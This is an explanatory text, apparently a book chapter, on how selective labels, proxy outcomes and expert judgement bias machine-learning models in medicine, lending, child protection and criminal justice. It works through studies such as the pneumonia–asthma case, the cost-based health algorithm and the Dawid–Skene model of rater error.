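The board game Go has an even clearer outcome. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared two networks of the same design. One learned to predict strong human players' moves from records of their games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Before each move, it used its current network to search through possible continuations. It then adjusted the network to choose the moves the search had favoured and to predict the winner more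 accurately.

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, and at first it also played better. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training, but would still have looked like the weaker player if the two had been scored by their agreement with experts. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later favored variations that they had not used.

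Go meets all three conditions for removing a blind spot. The board shows everything relevant to the game, the rules determine the winner whatever anyone thinks of the moves, and a program can try moves that experts would dismiss and see how the game ends. Hospitals can't experiment on patients this way, and they see each patient's outcome only under the treatment the patient received.

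## Outcomes that are seen only where experts chose to look

Outcome labels can correct a blind spot only if somebody collects them for the people experts overlook, and usually nobody does. Doctors order an angiogram when they suspect a blocked artery. A court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them, and a bank sees repayments only on the loans it grants. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because an expert's decision determines which cases get a label.

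Let $D$ be 1 if the expert took the action that reveals the outcome, such as ordering the test, and 0 if not. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on the recorded outcomes estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the rate of illness among tested patients, instead of $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the rate among all patients who look the same. Write $\pi$ for the share of patients with description $X$ whom experts test, $p_1$ for the rate of illness among the tested and $p_0$ for the rate among the untested. Then

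$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \pi p_1 + (1-\pi)\,p_0,$$

and the model, which learns $p_1$, is wrong by $(1-\pi)(p_1-p_0)$. The records show $\pi$ and $p_1$ but contain nothing about $p_0$.

In the example of ten thousand patients, 300 people shared an unusual pattern and 200 of them were ill. Suppose the hospital tests only people whom an expert calls ill. The expert calls 5% of people with the pattern ill, regardless of whether they are, so about 15 get a test and 10 of those are ill. The illness rate among those tested is 0.67, the same as among all 300, because the expert's choice of whom to call ill among people with the pattern is unrelated to who is ill. A model could learn to correct the blind spot from these tests alone. But the hospital would need about 21,000 patients to collect 32 labelled people with the pattern, compared with 1,100 if it tested at random.

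If experts never tested anyone with the pattern, the model would have no labels for such people and would have to guess from people without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is common under selective labels, since the cases experts find easiest to dismiss never enter the training data. A standard correction weights each tested patient by $1/\pi$, so that rarely tested kinds of patient count for more, but this can't help where $\pi$ is zero.

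The doctors might also choose whom to test based on something missing from the data, such as how pale a patient looks. Then 14 of the 15 tested people might be ill, and the model would learn a rate of 0.93. More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

The blind spot also returns if a hospital records every untested patient as healthy. A model trained on those records learns $\pi p_1$, which for the unusual pattern is $0.05 \times 0.67$, or about 0.03. This is even lower than the average expert label of 0.05.

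The problem remains if a model takes over the decisions, because the model then selects which outcomes are seen. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one kind of applicant, all of whom turn out well. Retraining on only the accepted applicants then pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed.

### When treatment changes the outcome

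In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One model predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct under existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk low.

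No labels were missing here, since the records listed who died. But they could not show how the patients with asthma would have done with ordinary care.

After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions can make it impossible to know whether a patient would have regained consciousness. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, this outcome is unknowable because doctors withdrew or limited life support, or because another condition, such as organ failure, cut recovery short. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover will largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw or limit life support. Its pessimistic forecasts could then lead doctors to withdraw treatment from similar patients, whose deaths would seem to confirm the forecasts.

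Shen and colleagues used three to five experts' estimates of the chance that each of the 1,429 patients would have woken up and left hospital if treatment had continued. Training a model to agree with these estimates generally made it less accurate on the patients whose outcomes were known. Shen and colleagues are right to treat the estimates as beliefs and not as the truth, because if doctors are too pessimistic about some kind of patient, experts from the same profession may well be too.

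### Who gets a diagnosis

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure patients' outcomes imperfectly, and that models trained on those data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. A stroke, for example, enters the record only if the patient goes to hospital and a doctor there looks for it and recognises it. A model that predicts recorded strokes therefore also predicts who seeks and receives care. If two people have the same chance of a stroke but one sees doctors more often, the model may rate that person as higher risk.

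In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) found that doctors in Florida missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. Philip and Ozkaya could count the missed strokes because later records can reveal strokes that doctors failed to diagnose at first. A model trained on the first diagnosis would underestimate the risk for Black patients because they were tested less.

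### Checking doctors' decisions about heart attacks

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) later showed a way to detect doctors' mistakes even though the doctors had decided which patients to test. It used the records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. After 2.9% of the visits, doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery with an angiogram or a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive test.

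They trained a model on tested patients to predict a positive test from 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived. Because the model learned from selective labels, they did not trust its predictions and used them only to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged. They then looked at what happened to each group. A poor model might lead them to pick the wrong groups and miss real mistakes, but it could not make a good decision look like a bad one.

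For tested patients, the check is simple because everyone has a result. In the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer converted these rates into the cost of each year of life gained. The average cost of \$89,714 looks worthwhile, but the cost was \$1.35 million in the fifth of patients at lowest risk. At a limit of \$150,000 per year of life, 62% of the tests were not worth doing.

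Under-testing is harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons to skip the others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer refused to fill in the missing results with the model's predictions (imputation). In the data they had set aside for evaluation, 266 tests were positive. The model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had skipped would produce 2,738 more positive tests, which is implausible.

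The model did not include patients' ECGs, which doctors see. The researchers therefore trained a new model that included the ECG, using patients who had one on file. The predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, and for every one of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. The doctors had been using the ECG sensibly, so $p_0$ was lower than $p_1$, and imputation would have counted many of their good decisions as mistakes. The ECG is also only one of many things that doctors see and the model lacks.

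The researchers looked for signs of missed heart attacks in the 30 days after the visit instead of imputing outcomes. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses confirmed by a blood test. Common clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such events is above 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, so testing everyone would make no sense. But the rate was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. Together, these two groups made up less than 1% of untested patients. In all, 6.9% of untested patients were in groups with rates clearly above the threshold.

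Deaths came from national records, so they show up whether or not a doctor had suspected heart trouble. The other events show up only if the patient returned to the same hospital system, so their true rates may be higher than recorded.

A doctor might also recognise the danger but skip the test because the patient is too frail for surgery. Frailty doesn't explain skipping an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of a heart problem. The researchers therefore looked at high-risk patients who had neither the test nor an ECG, and found that 4.3% had one of these events within 30 days.

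The most direct evidence comes from a natural experiment. Some triage shifts send more patients for testing than others, and which shift a patient gets is largely chance. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts after adjusting for the hour, day of the week and time of year. On average, arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. But among the highest-risk fifth of patients, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third, lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones.

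This comparison assumes that a shift affects survival only through testing. Patients' age, sex, income and risk factors were similar across shifts. If high-testing shifts gave better care in general, low-risk patients should have benefited too, but they didn't. The experiment provides no evidence about patients whom every shift leaves untested. Estimates of how many worthwhile tests doctors skip range from 16% to nearly 100% of the number they now perform.

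The mistakes followed a pattern. At the same predicted risk, doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients who complained of chest pain. The formula that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted positive tests used 224. Doctors seem to use a few well-known signs reasonably well and neglect many weaker ones.

Telling doctors to test less would not solve the problem, because the lowest-testing shifts tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3% on the highest-testing shifts. The researchers also found over-testing and under-testing in insurance records of 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients across the United States, although those records had no ECGs and could not be used to compare shifts.

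### Strict and lenient decision-makers

The comparison of shifts works because a patient whom one team leaves untested might have had a test from another. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, turn this idea into a way of training models. Let $Z$ be the person who decides the case. If chance determines who that is, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY, Z \mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Z \mid X)},$$

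provided that a further assumption holds. Suppose three doctors see similar patients, all with the same recorded description.

| Doctor | Share of patients tested | Found ill | Found healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 25% | 5% |

With two doctors, the formula divides the difference in the share of patients found ill by the difference in the share tested. Doctor B's share tested is 30 percentage points higher than doctor A's, and the share found ill is 12 points higher, so the estimated rate of illness is 12/30, or 40%. The formula applies this rate to everyone with that description, including those whom neither doctor tests. This step relies on the further assumption, which is roughly that the unrecorded features that make one doctor more likely than another to test a patient are unrelated to the patient's risk. Chen and colleagues call the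 assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

The formula fails for doctors B and C because they differ in skill as well as in how readily they test. B tests 10% more of the patients than C but finds 5% fewer ill, so the formula gives an impossible rate of −50%. Such failures can be harder to see in real data. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* describes three imaginary judges who find 59%, 54% and 51% of people liable. The judge at 59% looks the strictest but is the most accurate, with the highest share of negligent people found liable and the lowest share of careful ones.

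The same table still gives useful limits without the further assumption. Doctor C's results show that at least 25% of the patients are ill, and doctor B's show that at least 20% are healthy. Because the doctors see similar patients, the true rate of illness must lie between 25% and 80%. Chen and colleagues derive limits of this kind for the general case and train classifiers to perform as well as possible in the worst case that the limits allow.

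*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a lender judging an AI system before putting it in charge. If the system would refuse a loan that an officer granted, the repayment record shows which decision was right. If the system would grant a loan that the officer refused, there is no repayment record, so the uncertainty grows with the number of such applicants. Randomly assigning applicants to two groups of officers with different rules reduces this uncertainty, because each group grants some loans that the other would refuse.

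All these comparisons depend on decision-makers disagreeing, and they rarely disagree in a blind spot. If even the most lenient doctor never tests people with the unusual pattern, we can't learn anything about that pattern by comparing doctors.

### Testing whether a judge misjudges risk

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether an expert is mistaken. A judge who detains a defendant whom a model rates as safe may have information that isn't in the model's data, or may care more about some kinds of error than others. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2021) works out when the judge's decisions can rule out both explanations.

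The test needs two assumptions. The researcher must name some recorded characteristics that affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds being wrong. For example, a judge might treat defendants of different races differently out of prejudice but consider past failures to appear only as evidence of risk. The researcher must also have an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have missed court. In New York City, where chance largely determines which judge hears a case, the records of more lenient judges provide this limit.

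Suppose a judge releases some defendants from one group, and 40% of those released miss court. The judge also detains defendants from a second group, of whom at most 30% would have missed court. The groups differ only in characteristics that should affect the judge's decisions only through the estimate of risk. A judge with accurate beliefs would therefore use the same risk cutoff for both groups, releasing people below it and detaining people above it. But that cutoff would have to be at least 40% to explain the releases and at most 30% to explain the detentions. This is impossible whatever private information the judge has, so the judge must be misjudging the risk.

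Rambachan applied the test to judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes of this kind. The errors were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Letting an algorithm decide only those cases did at least as well as the judges on the study's measure of social welfare, and up to 20% better. Letting it decide every case could do up to 25% worse than the judges, depending on how the measure weighs missed court dates against detention.

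The 20% figure is a lower limit. Without either assumption, any pattern of decisions is consistent with a judge who makes no mistakes. The test is also weak where all judges detain the same kind of defendant, because then there are no similar released defendants to show what the detained ones would have done.

### Ranges instead of a single answer

If we know nothing about the untested, their rate of illness could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true rate is between $\pi p_1$ and $\pi p_1 + (1-\pi)$. For the unusual pattern, with 5% tested and two thirds of those ill, the range is 0.03 to 0.98.

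*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that such uncertainty can make it impossible to tell which of two models is better. Suppose the outcome is known for a quarter of a group of people who look alike, and half of that quarter are ill. A model that calls everyone healthy and a model that calls everyone ill are each right about half of the known cases. If all the people with unknown outcomes are healthy, the first model's average error over the worst half of its cases is 0.25 and the second's is 1. If they are all ill, the figures are reversed.

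Mansouri narrows the range by requiring the odds of illness among untested cases to be within a factor $\Gamma$ of the odds among tested cases that look the same. For the unusual pattern, the odds among the tested are 2 to 1. With $\Gamma = 2$, the odds among the untested lie between 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the true rate lies between 0.51 and 0.79, so the pattern would be flagged with a cut-off of one half. With $\Gamma = 3$, the range widens to 0.41–0.85, and the true rate could be on either side of the cut-off. The records cannot determine $\Gamma$, so someone has to choose it from outside knowledge, such as how much doctors learn from things that are not in the data.

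Some conclusions hold without any such limit. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy for two groups and its fairness, measured by how similarly it treats them. In some cases they can construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. To estimate the trade-off exactly, they have to assume that being tested is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded description, and that every kind of case has some chance of being tested. The ECG check contradicts the first assumption for heart attacks, at least when the ECG is missing from the data, and the second assumption fails if there is a pattern that doctors never test.

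### Testing cases that experts would skip

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling the remaining gap by trusting the experts. When experts almost never act on a kind of case, the model should take their negative judgement as the true answer. They tried this on data from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. They used the first report about each of 47,305 children and a cut-off of 5%. Trusting the experts makes sense when they are right, and it stops a model from making wild guesses about cases it has never seen. But if the experts share a blind spot, this method would build it into the labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge the danger and leave shared misconceptions to future work.

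They also suggest a safer use of the same idea. Researchers train one model to predict what experts decide and another to predict the recorded outcomes, then look for cases that experts confidently dismiss but the second model rates as risky. One of the two models must be wrong about those cases, and testing some of the cases would show which one.

Testing people at random needs the fewest assumptions, because nobody's judgement then decides who gets a label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer say they would ideally have tested some high-risk patients at random. But random testing costs the hospital money and can harm patients, since an angiogram exposes them to radiation and carries a small risk of kidney failure or stroke.

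Carefully choosing whom to test can reduce the number of tests needed. In the example, experts leave 9,265 of the 10,000 people untested, and 285 of those have the unusual pattern. Testing them at random would take about 1,040 tests to include 32 people with the pattern. If a model or a sceptical doctor had already singled out the pattern, it would be enough to test 32 people who have it.

Mansouri's method prioritizes cases where the hidden outcome is most uncertain and would most change the model's measured error, relative to the cost of revealing it. In an experiment that hid known loan repayments, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way typically removed 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when the cases were chosen at random. The method still relies on the chosen $\Gamma$ to determine how uncertain each case is. If the few tested people with some pattern were all healthy,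 it would treat the untested ones as healthy too and give them no priority, which is a reason to keep some tests random.

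## Outcomes that stand in for something else

A model trained on a complete record of outcomes can still be wrong if the recorded outcome is not the one that matters. For example, police record arrests rather than crimes, and insurers record spending rather than illness. Researchers call the recorded quantity a proxy when they use it in place of the true target. As with any outcome label $O$, a model trained on a proxy also learns the proxy's average error, however much data there is. If that error were the same for everyone, it would not change how the model ranks people. The error is most harmful when it differs between groups of people.

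### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), comparing its scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

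The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

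The algorithm did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs the next year averaged \$35,541 for Black patients and \$34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost \$1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for this gap, including transport, demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes to Black patients. An accurate prediction of costs therefore underrates Black patients' needs, and an audit that compared predictions with costs would find almost nothing wrong.

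Predicting costs made some sense, because sicker patients cost more on average and one purpose of the programme is to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it too judged them by how well they predicted costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different labels to see how much the label mattered. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

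| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by only a few percentage points in how much cost or illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

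Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With this label and the same features and training method, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

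The 84% depends on treating the number of chronic conditions as the true measure of need, but that number is also a proxy. It counts only diagnosed conditions, and Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker. If doctors missed more of their illnesses as a result, the real gap was larger than the study found. Need is also a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which nobody measured.

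### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

When no better label is available, engineers can still choose which features the model sees. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that including every available feature can make a model worse when the label is a proxy. The usual advice is to include them all, since a useless feature should do no harm.

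Suppose police arrested each of two people twice last year. One lives in a heavily policed area, where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other lives in an area where a fifth do. People in both areas commit two offences a year on average, though some commit many more and others hardly any.

Two arrests may partly reflect bad luck, so the best estimate of each person's usual rate lies between the average of two offences a year and the number of arrests divided by the arrest rate, which is four for the first person and ten for the second. If offending rates follow a gamma distribution with mean and variance 2, and arrests follow a Poisson distribution, the estimate is $4/(1+p)$ offences a year, where $p$ is the share of offences that lead to an arrest.

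| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Expected offences next year | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Expected arrests next year | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The person from the heavily policed area has probably offended less but will probably face more arrests. A model that uses the area to predict arrests would rate this person as twice as risky as the other. Without the area, it would give both the same score, which is closer to their actual offending.

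Let $Z$ be the feature in question and $X$ the other features. The criterion is to leave out $Z$ if, with $X$ held fixed, its correlation with the proxy and its correlation with the true target have opposite signs. To see why, let $g$ be the slope of the proxy on $Z$ and $h$ the slope of the true target on $Z$, both with $X$ fixed. If the model's prediction is linear in $Z$, adding the feature changes the expected squared error on the true target, for cases with description $X$, by

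$$\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid X)\; g\,(g-2h).$$

This is positive whenever $g$ and $h$ have opposite signs, so the feature then makes the predictions worse. Even when the signs agree, adding $Z$ increases the error if the proxy and the true target are on the same scale and $h$ is less than half of $g$. The linearity condition always holds for a feature with only two values, such as whether an area is heavily policed.

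Determining $h$ is difficult because it depends on the true target. If living in a heavily policed area were associated with much more offending, $h$ would be positive and the area might be worth including. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true target for a small group of people or, if that is impossible, trying a range of plausible assumptions.

They did the latter with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. Later arrests came from real records, but the researchers had to simulate later offending. The model that didn't use the area did better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record. The model that used the area did better when they assumed a strong enough effect in the other direction. The result therefore depends on the assumption, and the experiment can't establish which assumption is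 true.

Their second test had a better measure of the target. It used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, one with all 150 features and one with the 128 that remained after they removed demographic features and past costs. They then counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Because the researchers removed 22 features together, the result supports the general warning more than it tests the criterion for any single feature.

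Leaving out a feature also discards information. Someone who knew both arrest rates could have used the area to estimate offending correctly. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) builds such knowledge into a statistical model of how the true target produces the proxy, and reports that this can work better than dropping the feature. For arrests, though, the method needs good prior estimates of how the area affects offending, how offending affects arrests and how much offending varies. Where those estimates are uncertain, the paper recommends varying them to see how much the predictions change.

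### Correcting for known error rates

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, also start from knowledge of how the proxy goes wrong. Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the one it is meant to measure. For a yes-or-no outcome, let $\alpha$ be the proxy's false positive rate and $\beta$ its false negative rate. If these rates are the same for every description $X$, then

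$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \frac{P(O=1 \mid X)-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed cost as a proxy for medical need and estimated $\alpha$ at 0.37 and $\beta$ at 0.38. If 45% of a group of patients had high costs, the formula would put the share with high needs at 0.08/0.25, or 32%. If $\alpha$ were really 0.32, the share would be 43%. A small mistake in the error rates changes the result more when the proxy is worse.

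The error rates can also depend on treatment. A care programme may prevent a heart attack, while closer monitoring makes doctors more likely to diagnose one. In the cost data, the false positive rate was 64% among patients in the programme and 37% among the rest, while the false negative rates were 13% and 39%. The researchers think closer supervision may have raised enrolled patients' costs. But the hospital chose patients partly for their high predicted costs, so some of the difference probably existed before they enrolled.

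Their method therefore uses separate error rates for treated and untreated people. It adjusts the training loss so that, on average, the loss on the proxy equals what the loss would have been on the true target. It also gives more weight to groups of people who seldom received the treatment. This weighting assumes that every group had some chance of each treatment and that the data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. As the study of heart attack tests showed, doctors often use information that is missing from the data.

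Two suitable facts are enough to estimate the error rates. If some patients are known not to have a condition, the fraction of them labeled positive gives $\alpha$. If others are known to have it, the fraction of them labeled negative gives $\beta$. The condition's true rate in the whole population, perhaps from a separate study, can replace either fact.

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 60,000 cases and various error rates. Given the correct error rates, the method was 73–75% accurate, close to the 77% of a model trained on the true target. With estimated error rates, it was 65–69% accurate. The accuracy of a model that accounted for treatment but not for label errors ranged from 51% to 75%. That model did best when both error rates were 20%, because equal error rates don't push a prediction across the cut-off of one half.

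They also used data from two real trials, one of a health insurance lottery in Oregon and one of job training. They took the recorded outcomes as the truth, flipped some of them at random and checked whether each model could recover the treatment's average effect. When given the correct error rates, the method did about as well as a model trained on the unflipped outcomes. It did poorly when they estimated the rates by assuming that some people were certain to have the outcome, but in the Oregon data the highest predicted risk was only about 85%.

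Because the flips were random, these tests don't address the most worrying kind of proxy bias. If the error rates are the same for everyone who receives a given treatment, the proxy already ranks those people correctly, and the correction only changes the size of their predicted risks. It could not have moved sick Black patients up the list in the hospital study, because cost understated need more for Black patients than for white patients. The researchers acknowledge that assuming constant error rates can be unreasonable, including in that study, and suggest combining their method with ones that allow different rates for different groups. This would require knowing which groups differ and by how much.

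### What experts weigh and records omit

Sometimes expert judgement is closer to the true target than any recorded outcome. At the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, call workers try to identify every child at risk. The county's model instead predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home. The county chose this outcome because it is serious and depends less on individual workers' opinions. But many children at risk can stay at home if their family gets help, so a model trained on removals may not rank them highly. If workers relied on the model, the agency might investigate mainly families it would later separate.

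De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from both sources. Their method, label amalgamation, extends the earlier idea of trusting experts where outcomes are missing. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the expert's decision from the case record. Only one worker assesses each call, so the researchers can't measure agreement directly.
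2. Select the cases where the model gives one decision a probability above 95%. If chance determined who handled each call, this would be enough to infer that experts would agree.
3. Check that the prediction doesn't depend on a few people. Workers on different shifts receive different calls, so a confident prediction may reflect one worker's habits. The researchers estimate how each prediction would change if training gave slightly more weight to one worker's decisions, and they drop cases where a few workers have most of the influence or where workers pull in different directions.
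4. Use the expert's decision as the label for the remaining selected cases and the recorded outcome for all others, then train a new model on these labels.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are at least as accurate as the outcomes alone if, among the selected cases, the experts' decisions match the true target at least as often as the outcomes do.

In the simulations, 20 experts decided which emergency patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was hospitalisation, but patients over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority, and the experts knew this. The model trained on labels that combined expert decisions with recorded outcomes reached an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the model trained on hospitalisation alone. The result held even when every expert wrongly dismissed 72% of the younger patients without severe pain who would need hospitalisation.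 The experts' decisions on these patients were not predictable enough to pass the 95% threshold, so the method used the recorded outcomes instead.

The researchers then used 46,544 real calls to the hotline from before the county introduced its model. They also had two outcomes that none of the models saw in training: whether a social worker confirmed the allegations, and whether the agency offered the family services. The model trained on removals did poorly at prioritising cases with these outcomes, and the model trained on workers' decisions did poorly at prioritising removals. The model trained on the combined labels predicted removals about as well as the model trained on removals alone, and did much better on the other two outcomes.

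This is good evidence that call workers notice risks that removals don't capture. But the two further outcomes also depend on the judgement of people in the same system, and they exist only for calls that workers chose to investigate. If call workers and social workers shared a prejudice about some kind of family, that prejudice could look like expertise in the test.

Label amalgamation protects against a moderate shared bias, but when the bias is almost universal, the experts agree and the method copies it. In another simulation, all 20 experts dismissed every woman, and the AUC fell to 0.60, far below the 0.80 that the model reached with outcomes alone. When the experts instead dismissed 80% of the women who needed priority, the AUC was 0.81, because the method ignored most of their biased decisions.

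In the example of ten thousand patients, experts dismiss 95% of people with the unusual pattern, a rate right at the threshold. With a slightly looser threshold, the method would replace correct outcome labels with the experts' verdicts and learn an illness rate of 0.05 for the pattern instead of 0.67. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend checking whether the combined labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the simulation where experts dismissed every woman, the change was very large. But this check requires someone to suspect the right group, and the experts' shared mistake may concern a pattern nobody has thought to examine.

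### Choosing between an expert label and an outcome label

To choose between labels, an analyst first describes the true target without referring to any column in the data, for example "this child is at risk of harm". The analyst then divides the cases into recognisable kinds and uses the best available method to establish the true answer for a small sample of each. Within each kind, the better label is the one whose average is closer to the true rate.

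The label with fewer errors can be the worse one to train on. Suppose that in the example of ten thousand patients, an outcome label is wrong for a random 4% of people, about 400. A single expert is wrong about only 275, of whom 195 have the unusual pattern. Among people with that pattern, the true rate of illness is 0.67, but the average outcome label is 0.65 and the average expert label is 0.05. With a cut-off of one half and enough data, a model trained on the outcomes finds all 1,000 ill people and raises 100 false alarms, while a model trained on the expert labels finds only 800 of the ill people.

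The same comparison can favour the experts for other kinds of case. If call workers recognise children who need help but whom the authorities will not remove, a sample of thorough, independent assessments should show that the workers' average is closer to the truth for those children than the recorded outcome is. The model can then learn from experts on those cases and from outcomes on the rest. Label amalgamation also combines the two sources, but it presumes that experts are right when they agree instead of checking their labels against the truth.

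If nobody can establish the truth even for a sample, the choice between an outcome label and an expert label depends on what is known about the errors in each. The main concern with an outcome label is anything that changes the record without changing the truth, and does so more for some kinds of case than others. Unequal access to care distorts medical costs in this way, and uneven policing distorts arrests. The main concern with an expert label is whether experts find out when they are wrong. Call workers get little feedback on the calls they dismiss, because no investigation follows, so their confidence about those families is weak evidence that they are right.

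## Inferring the truth from several disagreeing experts

Often nobody can establish the truth, even for a small sample of cases. But a hospital may have several experts' opinions on each case, and their disagreements are evidence of how accurate each expert is. If two radiologists usually agree and a third often contradicts both, the third is probably the least accurate. Statisticians have built on this idea to estimate the experts' error rates and the true answers together, without any verified cases.

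### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard model, motivated by errors in patient records. The model treats the true answer $Y$ as a hidden variable. Its parameters are the prevalence $p$, which is the share of patients who are ill, and a table for each rater that gives the chance of each recorded answer for each true answer. For a yes-or-no question, rater $j$ calls an ill person ill with probability $s_j$ and a healthy person ill with probability $f_j$.

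The model also assumes conditional independence: once the truth is fixed, one rater's error says nothing about another's. The probability that $R$ raters give the labels $H_1, \dots, H_R$ is then

$$p\prod_{j=1}^{R} s_j^{H_j}(1-s_j)^{1-H_j} \;+\; (1-p)\prod_{j=1}^{R} f_j^{H_j}(1-f_j)^{1-H_j}.$$

If we knew who was ill, we could find the error rates by counting. If we knew the error rates, Bayes' rule would give each patient's probability of being ill. We know neither, so the algorithm, called expectation-maximisation (EM), goes back and forth between them:

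1. Guess who is ill, usually from the votes.
2. Estimate the prevalence and each rater's error rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Use these estimates to update each patient's probability of being ill.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, counting a patient with a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of an ill person and 0.3 of a healthy one.

Suppose three doctors examine the same 20 patients.

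| Patients | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ill | ill | ill | ill |
| 3 | ill | ill | healthy | ill |
| 3 | ill | healthy | ill | ill |
| 1 | ill | healthy | healthy | healthy |
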